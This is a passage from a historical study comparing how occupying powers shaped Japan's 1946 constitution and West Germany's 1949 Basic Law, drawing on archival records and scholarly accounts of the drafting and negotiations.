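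Accounts differ on how far the Commission's arrival drove the timetable. The National Diet Library's *Courtney Whitney's Memorandum Regarding Constitutional Reform, February 1, 1946* (2003) explains that Whitney's staff had learned of the Commission's strong interest in the constitution at a meeting with its predecessor. But in his last interview, with Frost (1996), Kades called the idea that MacArthur was racing the Allies "pure conjecture". As he remembered it, the section had a week to draft because Whitney was due to meet the Japanese on 12 February, and MacArthur thought a model constitution would be more useful than a list of criticisms. MacArthur also wanted a text ready for the spring elections so that the elections could serve as a vote on it.

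Kades, speaking fifty years later, could report only what MacArthur had told him. Whitney wrote his memorandum at the time and described his opinion as the joint view of all the officers in the section who had examined the question. They clearly understood the advantage of acting early. But the Mainichi story gave MacArthur a separate reason to act that same week, and the memorandum does not show which of the two moved him.

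### Nine days in February

GHQ's *Three basic points stated by Supreme Commander to be "musts"* records MacArthur's instructions. The emperor was to be "at the head of the state", with powers that came from the constitution and followed the will of the people. Japan would give up war, even for its own security, and would never have an army, navy or air force. The feudal system would end, and noble titles outside the imperial family would lapse when their current holders died. The last instruction was to pattern the budget on the British system. Kades doubted that any of the drafters knew what the British system was and said that any resemblance to it was "purely coincidental".

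On 4 February, Whitney put about 25 people to work on the draft and ordered absolute secrecy. The National Diet Library's *GHQ Original Draft* counts eight specialist committees and a Steering Committee above them that edited their work into 92 articles. In *Constitution of Japan*, Kades, Hussey and colleagues (1946) signed the draft as seven committees and the Steering Committee, so the library may have counted the Steering Committee twice. Kades ran the Steering Committee with two other lawyers, Alfred Hussey and Milo Rowell. They gave MacArthur a full draft on 10 February and spent two more days correcting it.

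The drafters included a doctor, a novelist, a newspaperman and a former governor of Puerto Rico. According to Gibney, most were liberals who had supported Roosevelt's New Deal. They knew very little about Japan. "My knowledge was zero," Kades said. The section distrusted the State Department's Japan experts because their affection for the country might make them reluctant to change it. Milton Esman, who was 24 and had just finished a doctorate, remembered believing that American experience "could be imposed and replicated almost totally in Japan".

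GHQ's Government Section had translations of a few of the draft constitutions that Japanese political parties and private groups had published. Its officers had already reviewed one of them in January, in the *Memorandum for Chief of Staff* (1946). The section's draft also kept the cabinet and parliament of the Meiji system. Elkins and colleagues take this, and the survival of the emperor, as a sign that MacArthur's team cared more about finding workable institutions than about exporting American ones.

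The committee on the emperor changed MacArthur's wording so that the emperor became "the symbol of the State and of the Unity of the People", with no powers of government and a position that came only from the people's will. The committee's leader, Richard Poole, told Gibney that they did not want the emperor to be merely decorative or to keep his old powers.

Beate Sirota, who was 22, wrote the articles on women. She had grown up in Japan, and apart from the translators she was the only member of the section who spoke Japanese. She borrowed a jeep and collected foreign constitutions from libraries in bombed-out Tokyo, taking a few from each so the librarians would not get suspicious. The American constitution had no equal-rights clause for her to copy, and Gibney found that the Japanese parties' drafts contained nothing meaningful on the subject.

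Sirota put in specific guarantees, such as public help for pregnant women and nursing mothers, because she expected male officials to evade anything vague. Kades thought such details belonged in ordinary laws and cut them, although she argued with him in tears. He kept her general principle in the GHQ draft, which would base marriage on the equality of the sexes and "mutual consent instead of parental coercion", and would abolish conflicting laws. The provision became Article 24 of the final constitution, in milder language.

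Sirota's article on marriage is the best evidence in the Japanese record for the value of an outside drafter. No organised Japanese group involved in drafting had asked for equality in marriage, and the men who would lose by it held nearly every office. But Sirota also knew Japan unusually well. She had seen how Japanese women lived and had taken their side, and she had no property or position there to protect. Colleagues who knew nothing about Japan left the subject to her.

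MacArthur approved the draft with one important change, the removal of a clause that barred future amendments from limiting or cancelling the rights in the constitution. The National Diet Library's *GHQ Draft, February 13, 1946* (2003) notes that the clause had already caused a dispute within the section, but gives no reason for MacArthur's decision. The clause would have let a foreign army decide that later generations could add to their rights but never lawfully narrow them. The surrender terms promised a government based on the people's freely expressed will, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that no vote can change. MacArthur may have reasoned this way, but that is only a guess.

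The draft MacArthur approved still described rights as "for all time inviolate". It also made the Supreme Court's rulings on those rights final, but allowed parliament to overturn the court's other constitutional rulings by a two-thirds vote.

### The meeting of 13 February

On the morning of 13 February, Whitney took Kades, Hussey and Rowell to the residence of the foreign minister, Shigeru Yoshida. Yoshida was waiting there with Matsumoto, the aide Jiro Shirasu and an interpreter, and they had the Gist spread out on the table. Kades, Hussey and Rowell described the meeting in GHQ's *Record of events on 13 February 1946* (1946). Their account has some theatrical touches, such as Yoshida rubbing his palms along his trousers, but the National Diet Library's *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government* finds no major differences between their record of what people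 said and Matsumoto's own notes.

Whitney told the ministers that their draft was "wholly unacceptable", handed out copies of the American one and went into the garden while they read it. When Shirasu came out to join the Americans, Whitney said, six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, that they were enjoying "the warmth of atomic energy".

Back inside, Whitney told the ministers that MacArthur had resisted growing pressure from abroad to investigate the emperor as a war criminal, but was "not omnipotent". Accepting the new constitution, he said, would make the emperor "practically unassailable". He then said the draft was the conservatives' last opportunity to stay in power, and that MacArthur would support them if they accepted it. MacArthur was not requiring them to accept it, Whitney added, but would put its principles before the Japanese people himself if they refused.

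Whitney never said that the emperor would stand trial, but the ministers had reason to fear a trial because the Allies had promised nothing about his fate when Japan surrendered (National WWII Museum history of the surrender).

When Frost suggested to Kades that Whitney's words had forced the Japanese to accept the American draft, Kades answered that they had remained free to write their own as long as it contained the same basic principles. He described the offer accurately, but it left the ministers a narrow choice. They could bargain over details but not over whether the emperor would stay sovereign.

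MacArthur also used keeping Hirohito on the throne as a bargaining point, although according to Gibney he had already decided to do so because he feared that "blood would flow in the streets" if anyone deposed the emperor. The ministers could not count on that, and the danger from the other Allies was real. According to the National Diet Library's chronology, the Soviet Union, Australia and the United Kingdom called for an end to the emperor system at the Far Eastern Commission's first meeting on 26 February.

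Matsumoto tried to reopen the question on 18 February with a further defence of his own draft. Whitney rejected it and demanded an answer on the American draft within 48 hours. Shidehara met MacArthur on the 21st, and the cabinet agreed to the American draft the next day. The ministers did not receive a Japanese translation of the full text until the 25th.

### What Japanese officials and legislators changed

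Matsumoto and two officials from the Bureau of Legislation, Tatsuo Sato and Toshio Irie, then turned the American text into a Japanese bill. GHQ had given them until 11 March but kept asking them to hurry. They handed over the bill on 4 March, still in Japanese because they had not had time to translate it, according to the National Diet Library's *Drafting the Constitution of Japan (March 2 Draft)*.

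GHQ's translators soon noticed how far the Japanese draft departed from the American one. Kades and Matsumoto quarrelled, and Matsumoto left early in the afternoon, saying he had to attend a meeting about the economy. Sato stayed, and from half past eight that evening until the next afternoon he and his staff went through the text with the Americans article by article. The National Diet Library's *Negotiations with GHQ and Drafting the Constitution of Japan (March 5 Draft)* describes how messengers took each finished part to the prime minister's residence, where the cabinet reviewed it on arrival.

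Changes continued until October. Kades remembered thirty or forty suggestions in that period, from GHQ, the Japanese and, in a few cases, the Far Eastern Commission. The most important differences between the February draft and the final text are these:

| Subject | GHQ draft, February 1946 | Final text, November 1946 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land | The state holds ultimate title to all land and natural resources | No such clause |
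| Parliament | One elected house | Two elected houses |
| Equality | Covers "all natural persons", with a separate article protecting foreigners | Covers "the people", in Japanese *kokumin* (nationals), with no article on foreigners |
| Armed forces | Japan may never authorise any | Japan will not maintain any, "to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" |
| Welfare | Laws must promote social welfare | Also gives people a right to a minimum standard of living |

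Landowners and companies had an obvious reason to want the land clause removed. The clause was also badly drafted, because it contradicted the preceding article, which made the right to own property inviolable. The officials who dropped it may have been protecting owners, fixing the contradiction, or both.

The second chamber is a better example of local correction. When Matsumoto raised it on 13 February, Whitney said Japan did not need a senate because it had no states to represent and was about to abolish its nobility. Matsumoto replied that most countries had two houses for stability, so that policy would not swing between extremes whenever power changed hands. Whitney promised to consider the point. GHQ eventually accepted a second house but insisted that its members be elected by voters, not appointed by the emperor.

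Foreigners lost protection through the Japanese changes to the draft. *Yosha Bunko's Aliens and the Constitution* traces how the references to "natural persons" and "aliens" had disappeared by the time officials put the bill into colloquial Japanese. Some articles in the final text still protect every person, but the general guarantee of equality refers to nationals. The largest group of foreigners in Japan were Koreans, who had come there under colonial rule and had no say in the drafting. Local officials removed a protection that outsiders had given a minority, much as Elster would predict of drafters who share the majority's prejudices.

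The new House of Representatives made the last two changes in the table during the summer. A committee under Hitoshi Ashida added the phrase about "the aim of the preceding paragraph" to Article 9. The preceding paragraph renounces war and force as means of settling international disputes, so later governments could argue that Japan may keep forces for other purposes, such as self-defense. In Article 25, Socialist members won a right to "minimum standards of wholesome and cultured living". This change did not protect anybody's privileges, and it went further than the American draft, which had only told lawmakers what to aim for.

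The Americans also made mistakes that nobody corrected. Kades told Frost that he regretted the closing words of Article 12, which make people responsible for using their rights for the public welfare. He understood that these words had limited rights he had meant to be absolute. The same idea was in the Americans' own February draft, which required people to use their freedoms "always for the common good".

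### Who first proposed Article 9

The earliest surviving text of the ban on war is the second of MacArthur's three points, which the National Diet Library treats as the origin of Article 9. The source of the idea is less certain. Gibney lists Shidehara, the emperor and Kades as candidates, but reports that most informed observers name MacArthur himself. MacArthur told American senators in 1951 that Shidehara had proposed the ban to him.

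Both men had reasons to prefer that story. A ban on armed forces would look less like a victor's punishment if the Japanese prime minister had suggested it, and by 1951 the United States wanted Japan to rearm. Evidence from Shidehara's own government also counts against the story. The Gist of 8 February provided for armed forces, and Matsumoto had argued strongly for them in cabinet. Shidehara may have raised the idea in private and failed to tell his ministers, but he did not put it in the draft his government submitted.

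The drafters disagreed about MacArthur's motives for having Japan renounce war. Esman thought MacArthur wanted a place in history as the soldier who persuaded Japan to give up its weapons. Kades believed he was partly an idealist and partly afraid that Japan would become a battleground between the United States and the Soviet Union. Gibney adds that a promise never to wage war made it easier to keep Hirohito on the throne, because he was so closely identified with Japanese militarism.

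Kades also changed the clause himself by crossing out MacArthur's words giving up war even for Japan's own security. He thought it impractical to forbid a country to defend itself. He told Gibney that this deletion and the later Japanese amendments gave "the color of respectability" to the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's present military.

### Hiding the authorship

At the end of the meeting on 13 February, Yoshida asked the Americans to keep the matter secret. Whitney answered that they had kept it secret for the ministers' "convenience and protection", not MacArthur's. This was only partly true, since he had explained in his memorandum of 1 February how useful it would be to MacArthur if he only had to approve a Japanese proposal.

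On 6 March the cabinet published the text as its own. MacArthur (1946), in *General MacArthur's announcement of a new Constitution for Japan, 3rd draft*, welcomed "a decision of the Emperor and Government of Japan". He mentioned "frequent conference" between his headquarters and Japanese ministers, but not that his staff had written the first draft. The surviving copy is dated 2 March, two days before the Japanese handed in their version and three days before the cabinet adopted the negotiated text.

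Occupation censors kept GHQ's part in writing the constitution out of the Japanese press, although the draft itself forbade censorship. Many readers guessed GHQ's role anyway. One Japanese journalist said that the text "smelled of butter", meaning that it was recognisably American.

The full story came out abroad on 3 July 1946, when Gordon Walker reported in the *Christian Science Monitor* that GHQ had written the constitution and imposed it on a reluctant government. Eiichiro Tokumoto describes the report's source and aftermath in an article for the FCCJ, the foreign correspondents' club in Tokyo. Walker's source was his assistant, Haru Matsukata, who had heard the story from friends and from a relative who edited a Japanese news agency. GHQ sent military police to the club to look for Walker and later refused to let him return to Japan from a trip to China. Matsukata was blacklisted and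 gave up journalism until the occupation ended.

MacArthur also hid the Allies' part. On 2 July the Far Eastern Commission adopted its own principles for the constitution. The National Diet Library's *Far Eastern Commission, "Basic Principles for a New Japanese Constitution"* (2003) reports that he did not object to their content but stopped their publication because publishing them would make Japan's independent efforts at reform look forced.

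The secrecy weakens one of GHQ's claims for the constitution. MacArthur wanted the election of 10 April to serve as a vote on the text, but it had been public for only five weeks and voters had no reliable way of learning who wrote it. The Far Eastern Commission asked him on 20 March to postpone the election, and he refused.

### What each side gained and lost

The conservatives around Shidehara got almost exactly the bargain Whitney had offered them. They lost the emperor's sovereignty, the Privy Council, the nobility's seats in parliament and the armed forces, but kept the throne and, for the most part, their own political future. Although Shidehara's cabinet fell after the election and Matsumoto lost his role, Yoshida became prime minister.

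MacArthur got a disarmed Japan and an emperor who could help him govern it. He also kept the other Allies from deciding the matter. The Far Eastern Commission demanded a chance to pass judgement on the final draft, and in May it set criteria for the constitution's adoption. By October, with the text nearly complete, the Commission could do little more than provide for a later review, as Australia's Department of External Affairs (1946) learned from its embassy in Washington.

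MacArthur and the American government did not fully share the same aims. In April 1946 the American member of the Far Eastern Commission joined the other members in asking MacArthur to send an official to discuss the constitution, and a senior State Department official concluded that month that trying to persuade him was pointless. An outside power may contain several drafters with different aims, and in this case MacArthur, who was in Japan, mostly prevailed over his own government.

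Most of what MacArthur wanted did little harm to ordinary Japanese people, and they wanted some of it too. Law cites polls from before and after the constitution's adoption in which the public supported a symbolic emperor, a stronger parliament and better protection of rights. The ban on armed forces is harder to classify, because it served the countries Japan had attacked but also appealed to people who had just lived through the bombing of their cities.

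### Was it imposed?

In *Parchment politics*, Hook and McCormack describe the draft constitution as a "virtual ultimatum" to a defeated country that still had no representative institutions. By their account, the victors demanded a symbolic emperor, popular sovereignty and pacifism, and would not negotiate on them.

Law accepts most of these facts. He agrees that the cabinet was never free to reject the draft's basic principles, but he distinguishes the Japanese government from the Japanese people. In *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution*, he calls MacArthur's move "agenda control" because MacArthur bypassed leaders who opposed reform and offered a text that the public preferred. Law also points out that MacArthur raised the possibility of a referendum soon after the constitution's adoption and that the government turned it down. Yoshida's reason was that public opinion was "diametrically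 opposed" to any revision.

This is good evidence that the public liked the constitution, but weaker evidence that they chose it. Whitney had said that the Japanese people should be free to choose between this constitution and one based on other principles, but nobody gave them that choice, and censorship limited what they could learn before giving an opinion.

A third group of writers stresses how much the two sides worked together. Elkins and colleagues speak of collusion, and Fuwongcharoen, in *The Origins of the Postwar Constitution in Japan*, argues that the Japanese had chances to bargain over the text, amend it and even dictate parts of it. Kades called it a "joint enterprise" but admitted that any military occupation is "inherently coercive". *We, the Japanese People* (2018) treats the constitution as a seizure of power by a short-lived alliance between the occupation forces and part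 of the Japanese people.

These readings conflict less than their labels suggest, because they describe the choices of different groups. Shidehara's ministers could not refuse the main terms, so for them the constitution was imposed in the sense used here. They then helped to conceal this, and they improved some clauses and narrowed others. The Diet could amend the text only with GHQ's approval. The public was less involved in the writing than any of these groups, although it probably had the most to gain from the new constitution.

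## The drafting record: West Germany, 1948–1949

In West Germany the three military governors began by setting conditions for German drafters, whereas in Japan GHQ wrote the first draft itself. The governors gave the conditions to the state premiers on 1 July 1948 in the Frankfurt Documents, reprinted in German History in Documents and Images' *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone* (1948).

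In the first document, the governors authorised the premiers to call a constituent assembly by 1 September, with about one delegate for every 750,000 people. The assembly was to write a democratic constitution of a "federal type" that suited eventual German reunification, protected the states, provided adequate authority and guaranteed individual rights. If the draft met these conditions, voters in each state could ratify it by a simple majority, and it would bind every state once two-thirds of the states had ratified it. The second document dealt with state boundaries, and the third outlined the powers the Allies would keep.

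The premiers bargained over names and procedure. They insisted on "Basic Law" and also replaced "constituent assembly" with "Parliamentary Council", as Birke recounts in *Britain's Influence on the West German Constitution* (1995). About thirty-five delegates then met at Herrenchiemsee from 10 to 23 August under Anton Pfeiffer. According to a State Department editorial note, they produced a report of several hundred pages with a complete draft constitution attached, and the premiers accepted it on 31 August. The Parliamentary Council opened the next day with this German draft to work from.

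### The requirements the Allies kept secret

The governors also had a longer list of requirements, which they did not show the Germans. Their governments had agreed on it in London in May 1948, and it survives as the State Department's *Letter of Advice to Military Governors Regarding German Constitution*. The three governments wanted a second chamber that represented the states and was strong enough to protect them. The federal government would have only the powers the constitution listed, and none over education, culture or local government. It could raise and spend money only for its own responsibilities. Judges had to be able to review federal laws, and parliament or the courts had to promptly review any use of emergency powers. But the governors were to judge the constitution as a whole, which left them room to disagree about how strictly to apply the list.

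In the British Cabinet paper *Germany-Basic Law (Provisional Constitution)* (1949), Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, explained that the secrecy was meant to avoid giving the impression at the outset that the Allies were imposing a constitution. GHQ in Tokyo had hidden its authorship of Japan's constitution for much the same reason. Because of the secrecy, the Council in Germany spent its first months writing clauses without knowing what standards the governors would judge them by. In November, Lucius Clay, the American governor, reminded the other two that nobody had properly told the Germans what the Allies had agreed in London.

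Each governor had a liaison office that followed the Council's work and hinted at what the Allies wanted, often at social occasions. Adenauer complained on 10 November that delegates misunderstood what they heard at cocktail parties, and asked for written notes. On 22 November the liaison officers delivered an aide-mémoire that repeated much of the secret list without naming its source.

The aide-mémoire had little immediate effect. The Council adopted a Social Democratic motion that treated it as a detailed explanation of the first Frankfurt Document and affirmed that the Council would continue under its mandate from the German people (State Department 1948, telegram of 2 December). Carlo Schmid, the Social Democrat who chaired the main committee, said it was inadmissible for the Allies to interfere before the text was complete. A British liaison officer reported that most delegates thought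 the Allies needed a West German government too badly to reject any Basic Law. Shidehara's ministers in Japan had never had that bargaining power. By the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union was blockading Berlin, and the Western powers wanted a German partner.

### The German parties and the Allied demands

The Allied conditions bore directly on an existing dispute between the German parties. The Social Democrats (SPD) held 27 of the Council's 65 votes, as did the Christian Democrats (CDU) together with their Bavarian sister party, the CSU. The liberal FDP held five. The SPD wanted a federal government strong enough to manage the economy and take heavy industry into public ownership. The Christian Democrats, and above all the CSU, wanted stronger states. Both sides expected the Christian Democrats to win under majority voting, so the Christian Democrats favoured it and the SPD opposed it.

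On most points the aide-mémoire was closer to the Christian Democrats' position. On 16 and 17 December Adenauer met the governors in Frankfurt and told them about the parties' disagreements. The SPD accused him of inviting the governors to intervene on public finance and the second chamber, on which the main committee had already decided against his party. The SPD considered a vote of no confidence in him but dropped the idea. Even before the meeting, the British liaison officer, R. A. A. Chaput de Saintonge, had the impression that Adenauer hoped the governors would get his party out of its difficulties. If so, a local faction was looking abroad for an ally, as Bedford had threatened at Philadelphia.

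The parties still reached their own compromise. In early 1949 a committee of five worked through the technical questions, guided by the FDP's Hermann Höpker-Aschoff, a former Prussian finance minister. The SPD accepted the Bundesrat, a second chamber of delegates from the state governments, and the draft gave the SPD and FDP most of what they wanted on finance. The main committee passed the draft on 10 February and submitted it to the governors the same day.

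The governors discussed it six days later, and Murphy (1949) reported their views in *The United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Assistant Secretary*. Clay thought that the draft left the states with almost no financial powers and that the Allies could probably get what they wanted only by dictating it. He was prepared to refuse the draft even if that meant having no West German government. Pierre Koenig, the French governor, agreed with all of Clay's criticisms. Brian Robertson, the British governor, admitted that the draft departed from the aide-mémoire but argued that the Bundesrat's powers partly made up for it. He warned that the finance clauses were vital to the SPD, which might defeat the whole constitution in the states where it had a majority.

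On 2 March the three Military Governors presented the Council's representatives with a joint statement in which they proposed new wording for the articles on federal legislation and taxation and asked for changes to the rules on civil servants. They also said they would suspend Berlin's membership, put off any redrawing of state boundaries until a peace treaty, and keep control of federal police powers. They told the Germans that the wording was not rigid but that they expected a great effort to comply.

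### The supervisors take sides

In November 1948 a British official wrote that the CDU would gain more than the SPD if the Allies insisted on changes. By April 1949 the Foreign Office was telling ministers that the Allies had divided along German party lines. Its secret memorandum, circulated to the British Cabinet as *Germany* (1949), reported that on finance the French and Americans were backing "the Right wing and Federalist Christian Democrats", while Britain backed the Social Democrats.

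The three powers had different reasons. France feared that a strong German state would threaten it again. Clay shared some of that fear, but he also opposed public ownership of industry and suspected that the SPD wanted a strong federal government to bring it about. Britain's Labour government favoured the SPD's plans. Bevin preferred majority voting in principle, but a Christian Democratic victory would have left that party free to appoint the first federal civil servants. He therefore accepted a large element of proportional representation, which would help the SPD into a coalition. Although he had no seat at stake, Bevin weighed party advantage just as Elster's local drafters do when they choose electoral rules.

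Birke, who worked only from British archives, argues against calling this a one-sided preference. He thinks the British mainly wanted to keep the SPD inside the settlement, and there is good evidence for this. In November 1948 the Foreign Office held that no Basic Law could last long if one of the major parties opposed its main provisions, which is close to the theory of self-enforcing constitutions. Robertson also told London in March that if the Christian Democrats and the FDP pushed through a more federal draft, he would refuse to accept it without asking London first. Such a draft would have met the Allied requirements, but he thought states with SPD majorities would not ratify it. His refusal would have helped both the SPD and the constitution's chances of survival, so it is not evidence of which mattered more to him. Bevin's reasoning about elections is harder to explain without a preference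 for one party.

The British also sought the Vatican's help in preserving the compromise. Catholic bishops, led by Cardinal Frings of Cologne, opposed the draft because it did not protect church schools as they wished. On 3 March the Foreign Office asked the pope's representative in London to have the Vatican restrain them. The Vatican answered that the Socialists would have to give way first, and the British dropped the matter.

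The Parliamentary Council set up a Committee of Seven, with members from every party except the Communists, to answer the governors' statement. The committee conceded almost nothing on the disputed points. On 19 March Robertson wrote to Clay that he would not join in any further pressure on the Germans. Clay replied on 21 March that he could only "let events take their course". Robertson reported to London the next day that Clay had complained in conversation that the committee's proposals would create a state more centralised than Hitler's. When the Allied liaison officers met the committee on 25 March, the French officer declared the meeting over before it had properly begun. The Germans could now see that the three powers disagreed, which gave them even less reason to concede.

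### The concession of 8 April

Bevin took the dispute to Washington, where the American, British and French foreign ministers met in early April. George Kennan of the State Department had already recommended accepting the Committee of Seven's proposals, and the French government now cared more about the new Atlantic alliance than about keeping Germany weak. But on 5 April the ministers sent the Council a short message asking it to give "due consideration" to the governors' recommendations. The Germans took it to mean that nothing had changed. The FDP began to move towards the Christian Democrats, and the SPD tried to pass the draft quickly but failed.

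On 8 April the ministers agreed on a second message that gave up much of the governors' position. They promised "sympathetic consideration" to any finance clauses that made the federal and state governments independent and adequately strong. They were also ready to let the federal government give the states grants for education, health and welfare, if the Bundesrat approved each one. The British Cabinet paper described this as a concession to the SPD, which had always argued that West Germany could not survive unless the federal government could help the poorer states.

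The ministers let the governors choose when to deliver the message, but asked them to do so before opinion in the Council had "crystallised". Robertson relied on that request, while Clay relied on the governors' freedom to choose the timing. Clay wanted the German parties to settle their quarrel first, because he thought an early concession would reward the SPD for refusing to compromise. He still would not release the message when the governors met the Council's representatives on 14 April.

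Later that day Robertson met Schmid and Walter Menzel, the SPD's leader in the Council. He did not give them a copy, but he reported to London that he had given them "pretty clear hints" about its contents and urged them to present the ideas as their own. Nobody gave Adenauer the same information. Robertson claimed to have Clay's consent, but Birke doubts that Clay meant to allow so much, since Clay's papers suggest he had agreed only to a hint about federal grants.

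Robertson hoped that the news would strengthen the SPD's moderates, but at a party conference in Hanover on 20 April the party's leader, Kurt Schumacher, won a firm rejection of the Allied demands. On the same day Bevin complained to Washington about the delay. According to a State Department editorial note, Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked on 21 April that Clay be ordered to deliver the message, and the liaison officers took it to Bonn on the 22nd. The public knew nothing of this, and the next day Downs (1949), in *The Western Political Initiative in Germany*, told CBS listeners that it was a "surprise move".

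To voters, the SPD seemed to have stood up to the occupiers and won, while Adenauer, who had been willing to compromise, looked weak. During the summer's election campaign, he said that the British had tipped off the SPD, and Schumacher called him a liar. Birke finds that Adenauer was telling the truth. The British had given the SPD information that they withheld from the CDU, and the SPD then campaigned on the result.

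All the parties except the Communists agreed to a truce. They declared that each had acted on purely German considerations and "free of foreign influences", although by then both major parties had looked to an occupying power for help. On 25 April they met the governors in Frankfurt with a joint proposal and settled the remaining questions in a day. Robertson told reporters that both German parties had made concessions and that the governors had "also been very co-operative" (Papers Past's *Agreement on Form of West German State*).

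### Taxes and help for poor states

Finance was the hardest dispute. The Allies had asked that the federal government tax and spend only for its own purposes and that the states collect and use everything else. They reasoned that states dependent on federal money would soon take federal orders. The Germans' February draft gave the federal government a finance administration, wide powers to tax, and a role in equalizing revenue between rich and poor states. The Bundesrat would have to agree to tax laws that affected the states.

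Suppose a rich state can raise 100 marks a head, a poor one can raise only 60, and decent schools and hospitals cost 80. Under the Allied rule the federal government could not spend money on schools, because schools were the states' responsibility. The poor state would have to manage on 60 or tax its people more heavily. The German draft allowed a transfer of 20 from the rich state to the poor one. Clay preferred the American system of grants-in-aid, in which the 20 would come from federal taxes.

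On 25 April Clay expected Koenig to help him block transfers of state revenue but found that the French liaison officer had already conceded them. The governors then allowed both methods. Robertson remarked that, because of translation problems, the Germans took a while to realise that "they were getting what they wanted". The Allies still got clearly separate sources of revenue for the two levels of government, with tax offices divided to match.

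Robertson had helped to draw up the original rule and thought it a good one, but he told London in March that the Germans had convinced him it did not work in practice. A British commentary on the draft, printed with the Military Governors' statement, admitted more broadly that the Allies had drawn up their principles "without consideration of the German tradition or habits of thought". In this case local drafters corrected an outsider's mistake, though the SPD also gained a stronger federal government from the correction.

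German legislators later undid much of the separation. In 1955 they amended the Basic Law so that the federal government and the states shared income and corporation tax. In 1969 they added turnover tax to the shared pool and had the federal government regularly share the cost of some of the states' work. But tax administration remains divided, and state tax offices still collect income tax.

### When the federal government may legislate

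The second dispute was over subjects on which both levels of government could pass laws, such as economic policy. The February draft let the federal government legislate on anything that "must be uniformly regulated", a test its own parliament could easily meet. The governors' version of 2 March instead let the states keep the right to legislate unless a single state clearly could not do so effectively, or its law would harm other states. The Committee of Seven replied with similar conditions but added one that allowed federal laws needed for economic unity.

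The British watched this clause closely because of its effect on public ownership. According to Hansard (1949), the record of British parliamentary debates, the MP Austen Albu asked on 21 March who could legislate on the ownership of industry under the governors' version. The minister, Christopher Mayhew, answered that it would depend on the circumstances. Albu then asked who would decide, and Mayhew said he understood that the federal government would. If he was right, the federal government could have decided for itself how far even the strict Allied wording limited its powers.

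On 25 April Robertson helped find a formula that satisfied everyone. It let the federal government legislate where "the maintenance of legal or economic unity" required it, either to promote the country's economic interests or to give people reasonably equal opportunities. He told London that in essence it gave the Germans all they could want. The governors insisted on interpreting the final clause, Article 72, by this English text.

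According to Birke, Clay and Koenig meant the clause as a check on federal legislation, but it later served to justify more and more of it. The Germans themselves tightened the clause's test in 1994 by amending Article 72. Chaput de Saintonge argued that Clay's inflexibility had produced a less federal constitution than the February draft. Chaput had opposed Clay in the dispute for months, so his verdict should be discounted somewhat, but the final text did allow federal grants that the earlier draft had not.

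### Civil servants in parliament

The Allies added the third demand in November, after the Letter of Advice. They asked for a non-political civil service and for a rule that officials elected to the federal parliament must resign their posts before taking their seats. This was British and American practice. Under the Weimar constitution of 1919, German officials could sit in parliament without giving up their careers.

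The Council ignored the request. According to Murphy's account of the February meeting, Clay complained that the Germans had refused to comply and Robertson agreed, but Robertson thought the governors could get what they wanted by passing their own law. In March the governors told the Council only that any principles it adopted on a non-political civil service must match theirs. Bevin overstated this in his summary for the Cabinet, writing that they had instructed the Germans to provide for one.

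The Allies had wanted a prohibition, but the Council adopted Article 137 of the Basic Law, which allows legislators to restrict the right of public employees to stand for election but does not require them to. The Germans mostly prevailed, and the governors did not mention the subject when they approved the text. The outcome benefited officials who hoped to enter politics. The drafters may also have thought the old practice sound, and the Allies had never shown that it was connected to the collapse of German democracy.

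### Approval, and the referendum nobody held

After the Council passed the Basic Law on 8 May by 53 votes to 12, Koenig seemed ready to delay again. The British asked the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, to make him act quickly. The governors approved the text on 12 May, in the letter that German History in Documents and Images' *Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer* (1949) reproduces. They praised it for combining German democratic tradition with representative government and the rule of law, and then listed their reservations:

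- Every power in the Basic Law was subject to the Occupation Statute, in which the Allies set out the powers they would keep.
- The federal government could not use its emergency police powers without Allied approval.
- Berlin could send a few representatives to parliament but could not vote there.
- State boundaries, except in the south-west, would stay as they were until a peace treaty.
- The Allies would watch for any excessive concentration of power in federal agencies.

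The premiers, who wanted to keep the document provisional, had asked in 1948 for the state parliaments to ratify it, but in March 1949 the governors still indicated that they preferred a referendum in each state. Robertson privately told London that this would be "disastrous". He feared that Communists, the far right and Catholic bishops might together limit the vote in favour to about 60 per cent of those entitled to vote, and that the Soviet Union would exploit so weak a result. The state parliaments ratified the text instead.

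### What the Germans took from Weimar

The Allies required a federal democracy with guaranteed rights, but Germans designed most of its institutions, largely in reaction to the Weimar Republic, which had collapsed into Hitler's dictatorship in 1933. The Council reduced the president, who had been powerful under Weimar, to a figurehead, and introduced the constructive vote of no confidence, under which parliament can remove a chancellor only by choosing a successor at the same time. According to Country Studies, the Council also let the Constitutional Court ban parties that try to abolish democracy, because it remembered Weimar's openly antidemocratic parties. The court banned one in 1952 and the Communist Party a few years later.

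None of these ideas came from the Letter of Advice, and the British did not like all of them. The commentary printed with the governors' statement noted a "curious distrust of the people" in the draft, which left out the popular initiatives and referendums of the Weimar constitution. The British commentators worried that senior civil servants might run the government with little popular control. But they accepted the distrust as a natural result of recent German history, and they felt much of it themselves. Chaput de Saintonge described the average German politician as "the nationalistic animal of yesterday", but still recommended approving the draft.

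The origin of some other clauses is harder to establish. The Allies demanded limits on emergency powers, but Germans who remembered rule by presidential decree had good reason to want them too. The Allies also demanded a second chamber for the states. Germany had a long tradition of such chambers, and by late October 1948 Menzel and Hans Ehard, the premier of Bavaria, had agreed on its form. The officers delivered the aide-mémoire four weeks later. They had been hinting at Allied wishes since the Council began work, so they may still have influenced the agreement, but Menzel and Ehard had sufficient domestic reasons to make it. The new chamber, the Bundesrat, gave state governments a permanent share in federal legislation, and Ehard led one of those governments. The clearest Allied contribution was the separation of federal and state finances, which the Germans had not wanted and later partly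 abandoned.

### The Occupation Statute and the end of Allied powers

The Allies put most of their own interests into a separate document, the Occupation Statute, whose text the British Cabinet received in April. It gave the Germans full powers of self-government with listed exceptions. The Allies kept control of disarmament, foreign affairs, reparations, the Ruhr's industry, foreign trade and the security of their troops. They could also take back full authority if they considered this essential to security or to preserving democratic government. German laws would take effect after 21 days unless the Allies disapproved them, and any amendment to the Basic Law needed their express consent. A High Commission with one member from each power replaced the military governors in September 1949. Its decisions on amendments had to be unanimous, so any of the three powers could block one.

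In bargaining over the Statute, the Allies openly sought national advantage. British ministers wanted protection against trade discrimination and a way to recover what they had spent on Germany. The Americans wanted extra votes on trade questions that might increase the cost of their aid. These gains correspond to the outsider's 3 in the earlier worked example. The Allies put them in the Statute, which they promised to review within eighteen months, rather than in the constitution, so they could give up their powers in Germany without anyone having to amend the Basic Law. In Japan, MacArthur had written disarmament into the constitution, where it remains.

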